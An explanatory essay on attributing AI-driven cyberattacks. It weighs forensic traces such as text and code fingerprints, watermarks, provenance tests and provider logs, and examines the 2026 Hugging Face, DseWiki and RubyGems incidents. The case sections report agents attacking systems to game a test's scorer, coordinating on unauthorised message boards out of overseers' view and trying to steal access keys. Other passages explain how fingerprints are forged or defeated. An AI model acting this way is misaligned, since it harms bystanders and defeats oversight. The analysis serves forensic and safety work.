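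Once she counts the initials, the probability that the laboratory built the AI is between 24 and 72 per cent, depending on the prior she chose for it. Once she also counts the tools, the state is between 47 and 75 per cent and the laboratory between 8 and 43, so the state leads throughout. If the tools are public, the laboratory is between 22 and 70 per cent, and it leads at the top of that range but trails criminals or terrorists at the bottom. The single figures of 62 per cent for the state and 49 per cent for the laboratory hid the fact that only the state's lead doesn't depend on the prior for the laboratory.

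Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster introduced and Glenn Shafer developed, lets the analyst assign weight to a group of suspects without dividing it among them. If the attack needed a great deal of computing power, she might give 0.6 to "the state or the laboratory" and leave the remaining 0.4 uncommitted. Her belief that the state built the AI, which is the weight that specifically supports that claim, is then 0, while the claim's plausibility, which is the weight that doesn't contradict it, is 1. The gap between the two figures measures her ignorance, which a single probability of 30 or 50 per cent would not show.

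The theory can give bad answers when clues conflict. Dempster's rule for combining two bodies of evidence discards the weight on which they contradict each other and scales up the rest. In Lotfi Zadeh's famous counterexample, adapted here to the hospital, one expert gives the state 99 per cent and criminals 1 per cent, while another gives the laboratory 99 per cent and criminals 1 per cent. They overlap only on criminals, so the rule gives criminals 100 per cent, although both experts thought them very unlikely culprits. Philippe Smets's transferable belief model, a later variant, keeps the contradictory weight instead of scaling up the rest, and treats it as a sign that the answer may lie outside the list.

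A Bayesian would reply that the absurd answer arises because each expert gave one suspect no chance at all. Ordinary multiplication of likelihoods would produce the same answer from those figures. An analyst who allowed for the experts being wrong would not give any suspect a zero. Suppose each expert moves 1 percentage point from his favourite suspect to the one he had excluded. If the analyst starts with equal priors and treats the experts' figures as likelihoods, the state and the laboratory each come out at nearly 50 per cent and criminals at 0.5 per cent.

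The Bayesian answer to imprecise priors is less decisive. It usually starts from the Dutch book argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes as a test for self-defeating beliefs. Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But the argument assumes that a person will name one price at which she would buy or sell a bet. Someone with a range of prices can buy only below it, sell only above it and decline everything in between, so nobody can force a sure loss on her.

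The Bayesian can reply that a government deciding whether to retaliate has to choose, because waiting also has consequences. On this view, the government must act as if some probability were right, so it might as well state it. Ranges also fail to narrow if they start too wide. If an analyst claims complete ignorance and starts with every prior between 0 and 100 per cent, the initials, with a likelihood ratio of 6, will shift each prior, but the results will still span 0 to 100 per cent. Defenders of ranges accept this and recommend starting with a narrower range that somebody could seriously hold.

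Another school would leave priors out. The biostatistician Richard Royall, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, argued that scientific reports should give only likelihood ratios, because priors are personal and usually unknown. A forensic team could follow him by reporting that the initials favour the laboratory by 6 to 1 and leaving the prior to whoever has to decide. In attribution, though, the 5 per cent chance that a rival would leave or plant the initials is as much a matter of judgement as the 15 per cent prior. Varying that chance between 2 and 15 per cent, with the prior fixed, moves the probability that the laboratory built the AI between 73 and 26 per cent, about as wide a spread as the disputed prior produced.

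## What technical traces say about builder and operator

The hospital case used invented likelihood ratios. For some technical traces, researchers have measured how often a test picks the right source, and analysts can calculate real ratios from their figures. For others, such as network addresses, error rates are hard to measure because the culprit in an intrusion is rarely known. Most traces, even strong ones, are also evidence on only one of the questions about builder, operator and intent.

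### Text and code

Suppose the agent that attacked the hospital also sent long messages to the staff. Text from a language model has recurring patterns, such as frequent use of certain words or the same opening in every answer. A classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) can learn these patterns from text of known origin and then predict where other text came from. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls these patterns fingerprints of generated content. They are unintended, so an investigator can use them without the builder's cooperation.

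*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works, using 799 open-ended prompts put to 19 models. The models came from eight families, each one builder's series of related models. In the main test, the classifier had to choose between eight models, one from each family. It was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. If its mistakes fall evenly on the other seven models, its verdict favours the model it names over any other on the list by about 31 to 1.

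Accuracy fell as the researchers removed or rewrote parts of the text.

| What the classifier had to work with | Accuracy (chance is 12.5%) |
|---|---|
| The original answers | 81% |
| Answers without their first and last words, formatting, capitals or punctuation | 67% |
| The same, after another model had paraphrased the whole answer | 56% |
| Only the last 50 words of those paraphrased answers | about 27% |
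| Original answers in Persian, after training on English | 35% |

At 56 per cent accuracy the ratio is about 9 to 1, and at 27 per cent it is below 3 to 1. Accuracy also depends on the task. The classifier was right 95 per cent of the time on arguments and advice, but only 36 per cent of the time when the models rewrote a supplied text, because rewriting leaves little room for a model's habits to show. The commands an agent types during an intrusion probably leave even less room, but Modarres and colleagues did not test them.

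A more serious limit is that the classifier always picks one of the eight models, so its answer is wrong if a ninth model wrote the messages, however close the match. The analyst then has to ask how often the classifier would attribute an unlisted model's text to the accused model. If the ninth model resembled none of the eight more than the others, that would happen about one time in eight, and the ratio would drop from 31 to 6.5.

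Some unlisted models resemble a listed one because they were distilled from it, meaning that the new model (the student) learned from the output of the existing one (the teacher). For three such pairs, the classifier told student from teacher 75, 78 and 99.6 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, but it had samples of both. An investigator who has no samples of the student can only compare its text with that of models she does have, and the teacher may be the closest match.

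Modarres and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on mathematics problems and varied the strength of the change. The stronger the change, the more easily the classifier told the altered model from the original, but it often did little better than chance at telling neighbouring strengths apart. An investigator might therefore learn that somebody had adapted a model, but not which adaptation it was.

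Attempts to identify which model wrote a piece of code have produced results ranging from excellent to nearly useless. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) collected 32,000 C programs by giving the same 4,000 tasks to eight models. Their classifier picked the right model out of five 95.4 per cent of the time, and distinguished two closely related models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, 97.6 per cent of the time.

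*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) sets a much harder test, with code from 77 models in 11 families and nine programming languages. It scores classifiers by macro-F1, which penalizes both missing a family's code and wrongly attributing other code to it, and counts every family equally. The best classifier scored 33 out of 100, against about 6 for guessing. The classifiers that Orel and colleagues trained averaged 15 on code from models that had supplied training examples and 5 on code from new models in the same families. They were demonstrating a benchmark and did not try to build the best possible classifier, so 33 is not an upper limit. But an investigation resembles their test more than that of Bisztray and colleagues, who trained and tested on the same models, language and collection of tasks.

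The kind of mistake a classifier makes also matters. The best one in *AICD Bench* often labelled code from Google's Gemini models as coming from Gemma, another Google family. That mistake is harmless if an analyst only wants to name the builder, but it could badly mislead her if she is looking for the operator, because Gemini runs on Google's servers and anyone can download Gemma. The classifier also labelled 48 per cent of the code from StarCoder, an open-weight family trained mainly on public code, as human-written.

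If people wrote some of the code around an agent, authorship analysis can provide evidence about the operator. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) lists tracing the programmers of malicious code as one use of such analysis. Bisztray and colleagues cite a system that identified the right author among 8,903 programmers 92 per cent of the time, but also an experiment in which deliberate edits misled two leading systems in 99 per cent of attempts.

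### Watermarks and test questions

A builder can mark its model's output. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) explains that a text watermark is a statistical signal that software adds while the model is choosing its words, and an implanted fingerprint is a fixed response that the builder trains the model to give to a secret prompt. Either mark points to the builder or to a service that runs its model. Not finding a mark means little, because many builders don't add one and an operator who runs an open-weight model controls the software that would add a watermark.

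If a suspect model is still available, an investigator can also query it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes asking a model many times for a single token (a word or part of a word) and recording how often each answer comes up. It tested 165 models available through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models. The answers identified a model's family 59.5 per cent of the time, against 18.4 per cent by chance. The method was better at checking whether a model was the one its seller claimed. With the threshold set to make the rates of false matches and false rejections equal, each was 7.3 per cent. A match at that threshold is about 13 times as likely if the models are the same as if they are different.

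All these figures come from models that nobody had disguised. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes, and *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) reports that one model can pass as another in such checks. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that earlier methods let people claim ownership of models that weren't theirs. The cap on forgeable clues therefore applies to fingerprints too, however low their error rate on undisguised models.

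### Tests of descent

Many models are fine-tuned copies of somebody else's. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) devised a test for whether a suspect model derives from a particular parent. They give both models the same prompts, chosen so that the next word isn't obvious, and compare the first token of each answer. μ is the share of prompts on which the two agree. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the researchers measure the same share for control models that are not the suspect's parents, and call these μ₁, μ₂ and so on.

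The test reports descent only if μ is significantly larger than every control share. Making many comparisons raises the risk of a false result, so the researchers use a stricter standard. With ten controls, the most convincing comparison must have a probability below 0.05 / 10 of arising by chance, the next below 0.05 / 9, and so on down to 0.05 for the least convincing. If there are several possible parents, the researchers pick the one that agrees most with the suspect and compare it with all the others.

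Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, using 3,000 prompts for each. When the test identified a parent, it was right 90 to 95 per cent of the time, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true derivations. With more prompts, the test found more true derivations but also more false ones, because it began to pick up weak similarities between models that were not parent and child.

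The test's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four, chosen at random, the share of correct verdicts fell to 55 per cent in one collection and below 10 per cent in the other, which included many specialised models. Two medical models may agree often because both learned medicine, and comparing them with a general-purpose control won't reveal that. The test also misses heavily modified models, and Nikolić and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models now in use.

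A positive result identifies who trained the parent model. It doesn't show who adapted that model, which may matter more if the adaptation made it dangerous. It also doesn't show who was running the adapted model.

### Recovered model files

Investigators who seize a server may find the model itself, and can then examine its parameters and internal workings. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on what happens inside a model when it refuses a request. The method was tested on 76 models derived from six base families by fine-tuning, compression, merging or similar changes, and it traced all of them to the right family. The fingerprints of eight models with separate origins had an average similarity below 0.01. A perfect score on 76 models is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4 per cent, and the right family was always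 among the six candidates.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes another trace that depends on a model's parameters. The probabilities a model gives to possible next words satisfy a geometric constraint that differs from model to model. Imitating this signature is laborious, though not as hard as breaking a cipher, so finding it is strong evidence that a particular model produced the output. Modifying the parameters or the output removes the signature, so its absence is almost no evidence that the model wasn't used. Testing for it requires the probabilities, but a victim normally has only the text, and few companies reveal the probabilities to their customers.

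A file is very good evidence of which model it contains, but weaker evidence of who operated the model, because somebody could have put the file on another person's server.

### Are there too many models to search?

Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle argue in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (2024) that nobody can reliably trace a text to the model that produced it, even with unlimited data. If they are right, the accuracy figures above were measured on an artificially easy problem.

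The analysis starts from a standard of success that Gold proposed in 1967. An observer sees an endless stream of outputs from one source and guesses the source after each one. Every output the source can produce eventually appears. The observer succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is right. This must hold for any order of outputs, even one an adversary chose to mislead her.

An investigator can fail to identify a model from its outputs if there are infinitely many possible models. Suppose one model writes strings of the letter x of any length, and for every whole number there is another model whose strings never exceed that length. However many strings the investigator has seen, the model limited to the length of the longest one fits the evidence as well as the unlimited model does. Cebrian and colleagues compare the limited models to fine-tuned versions of a general model.

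The observer can succeed with a finite list of models if each is just a set of possible outputs. But real models also differ in how often they produce each output, and Cebrian and colleagues show that two such models can be enough to defeat her. In their example, both models write strings of x's of every length, but the first writes an odd number of x's half the time and the second does so five times out of six. An adversary hides this difference by showing the observer each string once, in order of length.

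Investigators seldom face an adversary who can do that. Suppose the observer sees twenty strings from ordinary sampling of one of these two models, and ten of them have odd length. The likelihood ratio in favour of the first model is then 1.8 to the power of 10, or about 357. Cebrian and colleagues accept that ordinary sampling would reveal the difference over time.

*Identification of Probabilities* (2017) proves a much more general result, that an algorithm given independent samples will almost surely settle on the right probability distribution eventually. The earlier version in *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities* (2013) requires that a program be able to list either the candidates or everything that is not a candidate, though the list can be infinite. Neither theorem guarantees an answer from a single message. Gold's standard, by contrast, is so strict that even very simple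 artificial languages can't be identified under it, as *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) points out.

The practical half of the argument concerns numbers. Cebrian and colleagues found 359 language models and 112 datasets on record by January 2025. They counted the variants that would exist if somebody fine-tuned every open-weight model on each dataset in turn. With C closed models, O open ones and D datasets, the total is

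N = C + O × (1 + D)

The number of possible derived models is more than 30,000 and doubles about every six months. It would be nearly ten million if people combined up to three datasets, though few of these models may actually exist. An analyst who wants to know who trained the original model also doesn't have to tell its variants apart. Nikolić and colleagues found that a derived model agreed more with its true parent than with any other candidate in about nine cases out of ten.

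The computing estimates don't support the conclusion either. Cebrian and colleagues calculate that Frontier, one of the fastest supercomputers, could score a text of 100,000 tokens against every known model in 1.3 seconds. They call their assumptions highly optimistic, but even if the scoring took a hundred times as long, it would finish in about two minutes. Their 200-year figure is for scoring everything Americans generate with AI in a year, which is far more text than someone investigating one attack has. On the same assumptions, Frontier would also take about two minutes to score one long text against 30,000 variants of average size.

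Limited access makes it hard to identify a model from its text. To score a text, an investigator needs the model's parameters or its host's help, and often the instructions the model was answering, because they affect which words were likely. A model that its builder has never released can't be in any outside library. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the intrusion was mainly the work of a research model that existed only inside the company. Hugging Face therefore couldn't have identified that model by name from a fingerprint of its text.

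### From the model to the operator

Finding an open-weight model barely changes the odds between suspects, since all of them could have downloaded it. Suppose, with invented figures, that among attackers who use agents, 40 per cent of state hackers and 35 per cent of criminals run a certain open-weight model. Finding that model favours a state operator over a criminal one by only 1.14 to 1. The ratio would be larger for an adapted version that had circulated only within a small group, because the group's exclusive access would be evidence about the operator.

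An attack that appears to use Qwen may have gone through a commercial service that keeps records, rather than a copy the operator ran privately. *One Token Is Enough* reports that a model sold as a company's own flagship gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model.

Network addresses, accounts and payments are more direct evidence of who the operator was. An address leads to a machine, an account to a customer and a payment to whoever paid. None identifies the builder unless the builder was also the operator. All three can mislead, because intruders work through other people's machines and open accounts under false names.

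Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes three campaigns in which users of fraudulent accounts, hiding behind services that relay internet traffic, were extracting Claude's abilities to train other models. Anthropic attributed each campaign to a specific AI laboratory with high confidence by combining such clues, which included matching network addresses, technical details of the requests, and in some cases observations by other companies. Didit's *The Hydra Account Problem*, a blog post from a firm that sells identity checks, quotes further details from Anthropic. Groups of accounts shared payment methods and had coordinated timing, and in one campaign the details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory.

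A forger could easily copy a public profile, but faking the addresses, payments and timing as well would be harder. Together, the clues are therefore stronger evidence than any one alone, though they may not be fully independent. But "high confidence" is Anthropic's own judgement about its competitors, and the company used the findings to argue for export controls on chips.

AI agents can also leave misleading account traces without anyone planning a false flag. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists additional third parties whose publicly exposed credentials the agents used in the attack. An investigator who traced those credentials to their owners would have reached people who had no part in the attack.

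### The harness and the pattern of tasks

A private harness, like an unreleased model, can be good evidence about the operator because few people have access to it, whereas a public one is weak evidence. Hugging Face's guess that its intruder had a harness made for security research was nearly right, since OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test. But many organisations do security research, so the guess didn't single out OpenAI.

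The best outside evidence of intent is what the agent looked for, took and left alone. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Extortionists have little use for those answers. If one in three runaway tests would produce such a search, but only one in 300 criminal attacks would, the search is 100-to-1 evidence for a runaway test.

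An attacker could imitate an accident of this kind, but would have to give up most of what makes an attack worthwhile. That deters criminals more than it would deter a state that only wanted to do damage and needed an excuse. The pattern also shows what the agent was pursuing, which may not be what its operator wanted. An investigator needs the operator's instructions to find out what the operator wanted.

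### The provider's records

A hosting company's log may contain those instructions. If the log matches the victim's records in time and content, investigators can use it to answer all three questions. The log is hard for an outsider to forge because it is on the company's own systems. A matching log identifies the session, while a fingerprint gives only a probability that a certain kind of model was involved.

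In the Hugging Face case, a match of this kind traced the attack to OpenAI's agents. Willison (2026) gives the dates in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company to ask whether it had been affected. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, so if it had denied involvement on 17 July, the denial would have been sincere but wrong. On 20 July OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in a separate internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

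METR, which evaluates AI models, then examined the records and found far more than the victim could see. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) summarises METR's findings. About 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, though earlier accounts had suggested one or two. Some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while trying to work out how to get past the test. Those messages are much stronger evidence of an accident than OpenAI's statement that it meant no harm.

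OpenAI controlled access to the traces. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of METR's account, says that two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

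Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also chose the dates, asking the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The restriction hardly affects the finding that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack. It matters more for whether the company was reckless, which depends on what its staff knew beforehand.

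Provider records that outsiders can check outweigh most other clues. If the agent's text resembles the output of one company's model but another company's records contain the agent's exact exchange with the victim, the analyst should believe the records.

### How hard each trace is to forge

A trace that is hard to forge can still be weak evidence about the operator if many people share it. The table lists traces roughly from easiest to hardest to forge. The order is a judgement, because the studies measured different things and there are no comparable error rates for accounts, payments or tasks.

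| Trace | Builder | Operator | Intent | Forging and sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and comments in files | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Anyone can type them |
| Network addresses | None | Lead to a machine, perhaps a bystander's | None | Easy to borrow |
| Accounts and credentials | None | Lead to a customer, unless stolen | Weak | Often false or stolen |
| Style of text or code | Fair, if the model is on the list | Almost none for open-weight models | None | Open to imitation; distilled models may share it |
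| Harness | Weak | Good if private, weak if public | Some | Easy to copy once public |
| Watermarks, test questions and tests of descent | Good for the original model | Almost none for open-weight models | None | Skilled forgers can defeat many of them |
| Payments | None | Good, if traced to a person | Weak | Harder to fake than an account name |
| Pattern of tasks | None | Some | Best outside clue | Costly, because the forger gives up the gains |
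| Recovered model files | Very good | Depends on where they were | Weak | Hard to fake, but easy to share if open-weight |
| Provider's records that match the victim's | Very good | Very good, down to an account or team | Good, if they include the instructions | Hard for outsiders; the provider could alter or withhold them |

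## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 whose source was unclear at first

Matching records settled who was behind the Hugging Face intrusion ten days after it began. OpenAI's agents had also left traces on two public websites that May, but nobody publicly connected them to the company until September. Although most of the evidence was public throughout, people had no reason to suspect an AI laboratory.

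### Hugging Face: a list without the right answer

The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. By 16 July Hugging Face had used an AI model to reconstruct the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events. It knew in some detail what the agents had done, but not which model they ran on. It said the model could be a hosted one that somebody had "jailbroken", meaning tricked out of its safeguards, or an open-weight one with no restrictions.

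The models were running on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI itself had removed some of their safeguards to measure what they could do, so neither explanation was right.

The list omits a builder whose own test has gone wrong, because "jailbroken" and "unrestricted" fit only a hostile attacker. The omission is easy to miss because almost any model is either hosted by somebody or free to download, so "hosted or open-weight" seems to cover everything. An analyst who split 100 per cent of the probability between the two possibilities would have left none for the catch-all hypothesis, which was the correct one.

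The day before OpenAI came forward, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that Hugging Face had neither attributed the attack nor said what kind of model was used. It also mentioned that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Anyone who mistook the possibility of an open-weight model for a finding could have used the attack to argue for such a ban, even though the intruder used no open-weight model.

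OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies came to compare records. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, a day later than in Willison's timeline. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to a run of the ExploitGym test, but staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face about credentials that had turned up among files from an account the agents had used at another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had taken them. It also reported that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI announced its responsibility the next day.

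The matching credentials were much weaker evidence of a common origin than the server name and the shared account. Stolen credentials circulate, and OpenAI's agents had picked up some of theirs from public web pages, where a stranger could have found them too. OpenAI's report accordingly treats the credential match as showing only that a common origin is possible. A stranger would have had little reason to leave behind the server name or the shared account. If Hugging Face had already recorded the server name by 16 July, it had a good clue to the operator but could not recognise it as one.

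OpenAI also had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. Another alert followed on 5 July. So some employees knew before the attack on Hugging Face began that agents in this test were misbehaving, while the colleagues who contacted Hugging Face on 17 July were asking as a possible fellow victim. Different employees may therefore give different but accurate accounts of what the company knew on a given day.

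Early reports said the agents were looking for the answers to their test. Redwood Research later examined the logs with METR and concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. This correction hardly affects the conclusion that the attack was accidental, since an extortionist would have little use for either the answers or the scorer.

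It is less certain how far the reviewers could have contradicted OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that their remit excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after the period they examined. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told her that groups like METR depend on the laboratories for future access and have to weigh how hard to press them. A company's records can also be incomplete, even if it shares them willingly.

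### DseWiki: four clues and a customer who might have existed

DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, had received about 20 edits in the ten years before AI agents began posting lists of links there on 24 May 2026. A moderator noticed on 2 June and removed the pages as spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, trading answers to timed research questions. They stopped on 22 June but returned briefly on 1 and 2 July.

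Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have asked whose agents they were until August. According to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), researchers at the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit, searched the internet for traces of other AI agents after the Hugging Face attack, and asked a language model which kinds of site to check. They published their findings on 4 September as *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026).

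The most obvious clue was the names the agents gave themselves, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Nolan reports that roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. Anyone can type such a name, but someone trying to frame OpenAI would presumably have chosen a site that people read. The names are therefore fair evidence that OpenAI built the model, but much weaker evidence about who was running it, since a model may use its builder's name whoever the operator is.

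Of about 17,000 edits by the agents, 98.5 per cent came from addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. OpenAI trains and runs models on Azure, and Von Arx and colleagues consider it the leading AI company most reliant on that service. The figure is weaker evidence for OpenAI than it looks, because Azure rents computers to many other customers. If, to use invented numbers, OpenAI would run such a task on Azure 80 per cent of the time and other possible operators would do so 25 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 3.2. It would be the same for 17 edits as for 17,000, because the edits all result from one choice of where to run the agents.

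Within minutes of an edit, requests to read the same page usually arrived from addresses that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT's tool for opening web pages. Von Arx and colleagues counted 380,901 requests from that tool in June alone. A forger can't easily send requests from OpenAI's addresses, so this is strong evidence that the agents used OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI's customers use it too.

From 21 June, people apparently browsing by hand looked at the wiki from 13 internet addresses registered to OpenAI, and from 42 others that Von Arx and colleagues also attribute to OpenAI employees. The agents stopped a day after these visits began. This mostly shows that OpenAI's staff knew about the agents. It doesn't prove that OpenAI was running them, because a company that caught a customer misusing its models might also inspect the damage and then close the account. Anthropic did much the same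 when it banned the accounts of the group GTG-1002.

Von Arx and colleagues seriously considered that an outside customer might have run the agents. Their arguments against this are less striking than the addresses but bear more directly on the question. The agents used over 3,700 different names in about six weeks, which would be expensive for anyone outside an AI company. Their tasks resembled the exercises that laboratories use to train or test models, but the researchers found no published set that matched them. OpenAI's safeguards for customers would also probably have blocked some of what the agents tried. Any of these arguments could be wrong. A rich customer with private tests and a special arrangement with OpenAI would fit the evidence, but such customers must be rare.

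OpenAI at first told Reuters that it had not yet reviewed the findings, according to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, and TechSpot noted that the attribution lacked independent confirmation. By 7 September OpenAI had confirmed that the agents were its own, but Nolan writes that it did not say when it had learned of them. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. The 13 addresses appear to show that somebody at OpenAI was reading the wiki 75 days before the public heard of it. The European Commission had also received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when.

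Other volunteers then searched for more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes new finds made within hours of the first report. According to Reuters, the searchers connected these sites with the wiki by finding identical strings of text posted at about the same time, similar usernames, or work on the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. Everyone Reuters interviewed put the number of sites above ten, although Reuters couldn't verify every claim.

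These further attributions depend on the first one, so if the DseWiki agents had turned out to belong to somebody else, the agents on the other sites would have too. A username that matches one on DseWiki is good evidence if it appeared in June, but poor evidence if it appeared after 4 September, when anyone could have copied it.

### RubyGems: old evidence, new suspicion

RubyGems distributes code packages for the programming language Ruby. AI agents uploaded their first package there on 5 May 2026 and more than 2,000 on 11 and 12 May. The maintainers suspended new registrations for four days. One maintainer, Maciej Mensfeld, called the uploads a "major malicious attack".

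The maintainers treated the flood that month as an attempt to overwhelm the service. OffSeq's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* blamed "threat actors" with automated accounts. Socket, a security firm, examined over 150 of the packages, named the campaign GemStuffer, and found that they were collecting already public documents from the websites of British local councils. Reporters at The Hacker News wrote in May that they couldn't tell what the attackers wanted, according to its later article *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026).

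That puzzle was a sign that the list of suspects was too short. Criminals rarely go to such trouble for something they could download in a browser, and a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to do it so noisily. An AI agent assigned to look up council documents, but with restricted internet access, would have an obvious reason to take an indirect route. In May, however, few people outside the AI laboratories had any reason to consider that possibility.

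On 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attributed the May attack on RubyGems to OpenAI's agents in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They credited Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, with first noticing that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems. They relied on conversations with the maintainers and on packages that had been public since spring. They offered three clues, which vary greatly in value.

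AI wrote the code. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, rated the packages it checked as 100 per cent AI-generated. Kitts and colleagues acknowledge that this is evidence of a swarm of agents but not of OpenAI's involvement. It also does little to distinguish a laboratory from criminals, because by 2026 criminals were using AI to write code too.

Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, fifteen gave "oai" as their author, and one listed a contact address beginning "openai". Coincidence can't explain that many. About one in 2,200 random ten-letter strings contains "oai", so chance alone would produce slightly less than one such name, on average, among 2,000 packages. One name on the published list, "fooaid503724d", may be a coincidence, since it reads just as well as "foo" followed by "aid".

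Forgery is harder to exclude, but the timing counts against it. A false flag works only if people notice it, and nobody publicly remarked on these names for four months. In early May, before the Hugging Face attack, a forger would also have had little reason to expect people to believe that an AI company's agents were flooding a code library. The names are therefore better evidence than they would be in an attack today. As on DseWiki, they indicate who built the agents more clearly than who operated them.

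The remaining clue was the resemblance to the DseWiki agents. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found this clue the most convincing. He was probably right, but the resemblance is easy to overstate. Kitts and colleagues found 49 files that both groups of agents had tried to read, but those files belong to a later batch of 83 packages, which agents uploaded on 18 June. The May agents sought different files of a similar kind and used the same methods to fetch them. For example, 1,397 packages mention one web-reading service that the wiki agents also used heavily. Infosecurity Magazine noted that the May agents sought different files, but did not say that the 49 shared files belonged to the June batch, so a hasty reader could mistake them for evidence about May.

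Two unrelated operators would be very unlikely to choose the same 49 obscure files, so the June packages are closely tied to the wiki. Unrelated operators might well choose the same public web-reading service, since anyone can use it. The May packages are tied to the wiki less closely, by a habit, a type of target and the names. Together these links make a good case, which became much stronger once OpenAI admitted that the wiki agents were its own, because the wiki's attribution had also been disputed until then.

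OpenAI confirmed the finding soon afterwards. In a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, it said its agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". "Benign" describes only the assigned tasks. Kitts and colleagues report that the agents also tried to steal users' access keys, but could not tell whether the attempts succeeded. One agent left a comment in its code describing the package as a "malicious crawler". If investigators had found that comment in May, they would reasonably have read it as a confession of criminal intent, even though the operator had apparently only told the agent to look something up.

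According to Kitts and colleagues, OpenAI had never told the RubyGems maintainers about the attack. Willison thinks the company may have either failed to find the attack in its own logs or found it and kept quiet. The first explanation is plausible for some incidents because the logs are so large. In early October, Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) described a search through roughly 50 petabytes of data that OpenAI expected to take months.

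### GTG-1002: a known builder and a disputed operator

Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 operation in mid-September 2025 on its own service, where the group was using Claude against about thirty organisations. The model's developer was therefore known from the start, and only the identity of the people giving the instructions was uncertain. In its November 2025 report, Anthropic judged with high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

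The report describes at some length how the group used Claude, but it does not name the targets or give the evidence that connects the group with the Chinese state. It also omits indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file signatures, which security firms usually publish so that others can search their own systems for them. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont was among those who criticised this omission.

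The critics are right that outsiders have no way to test Anthropic's conclusion, though that doesn't mean it was wrong. If Anthropic had published a few of the group's server addresses, other firms could have checked whether those servers had appeared in earlier operations by Chinese or other groups. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, which showed both how capable its model was and how closely the company watched for misuse. In its defence, intruders learn from published clues what to change next time, and the victims may have asked for privacy.

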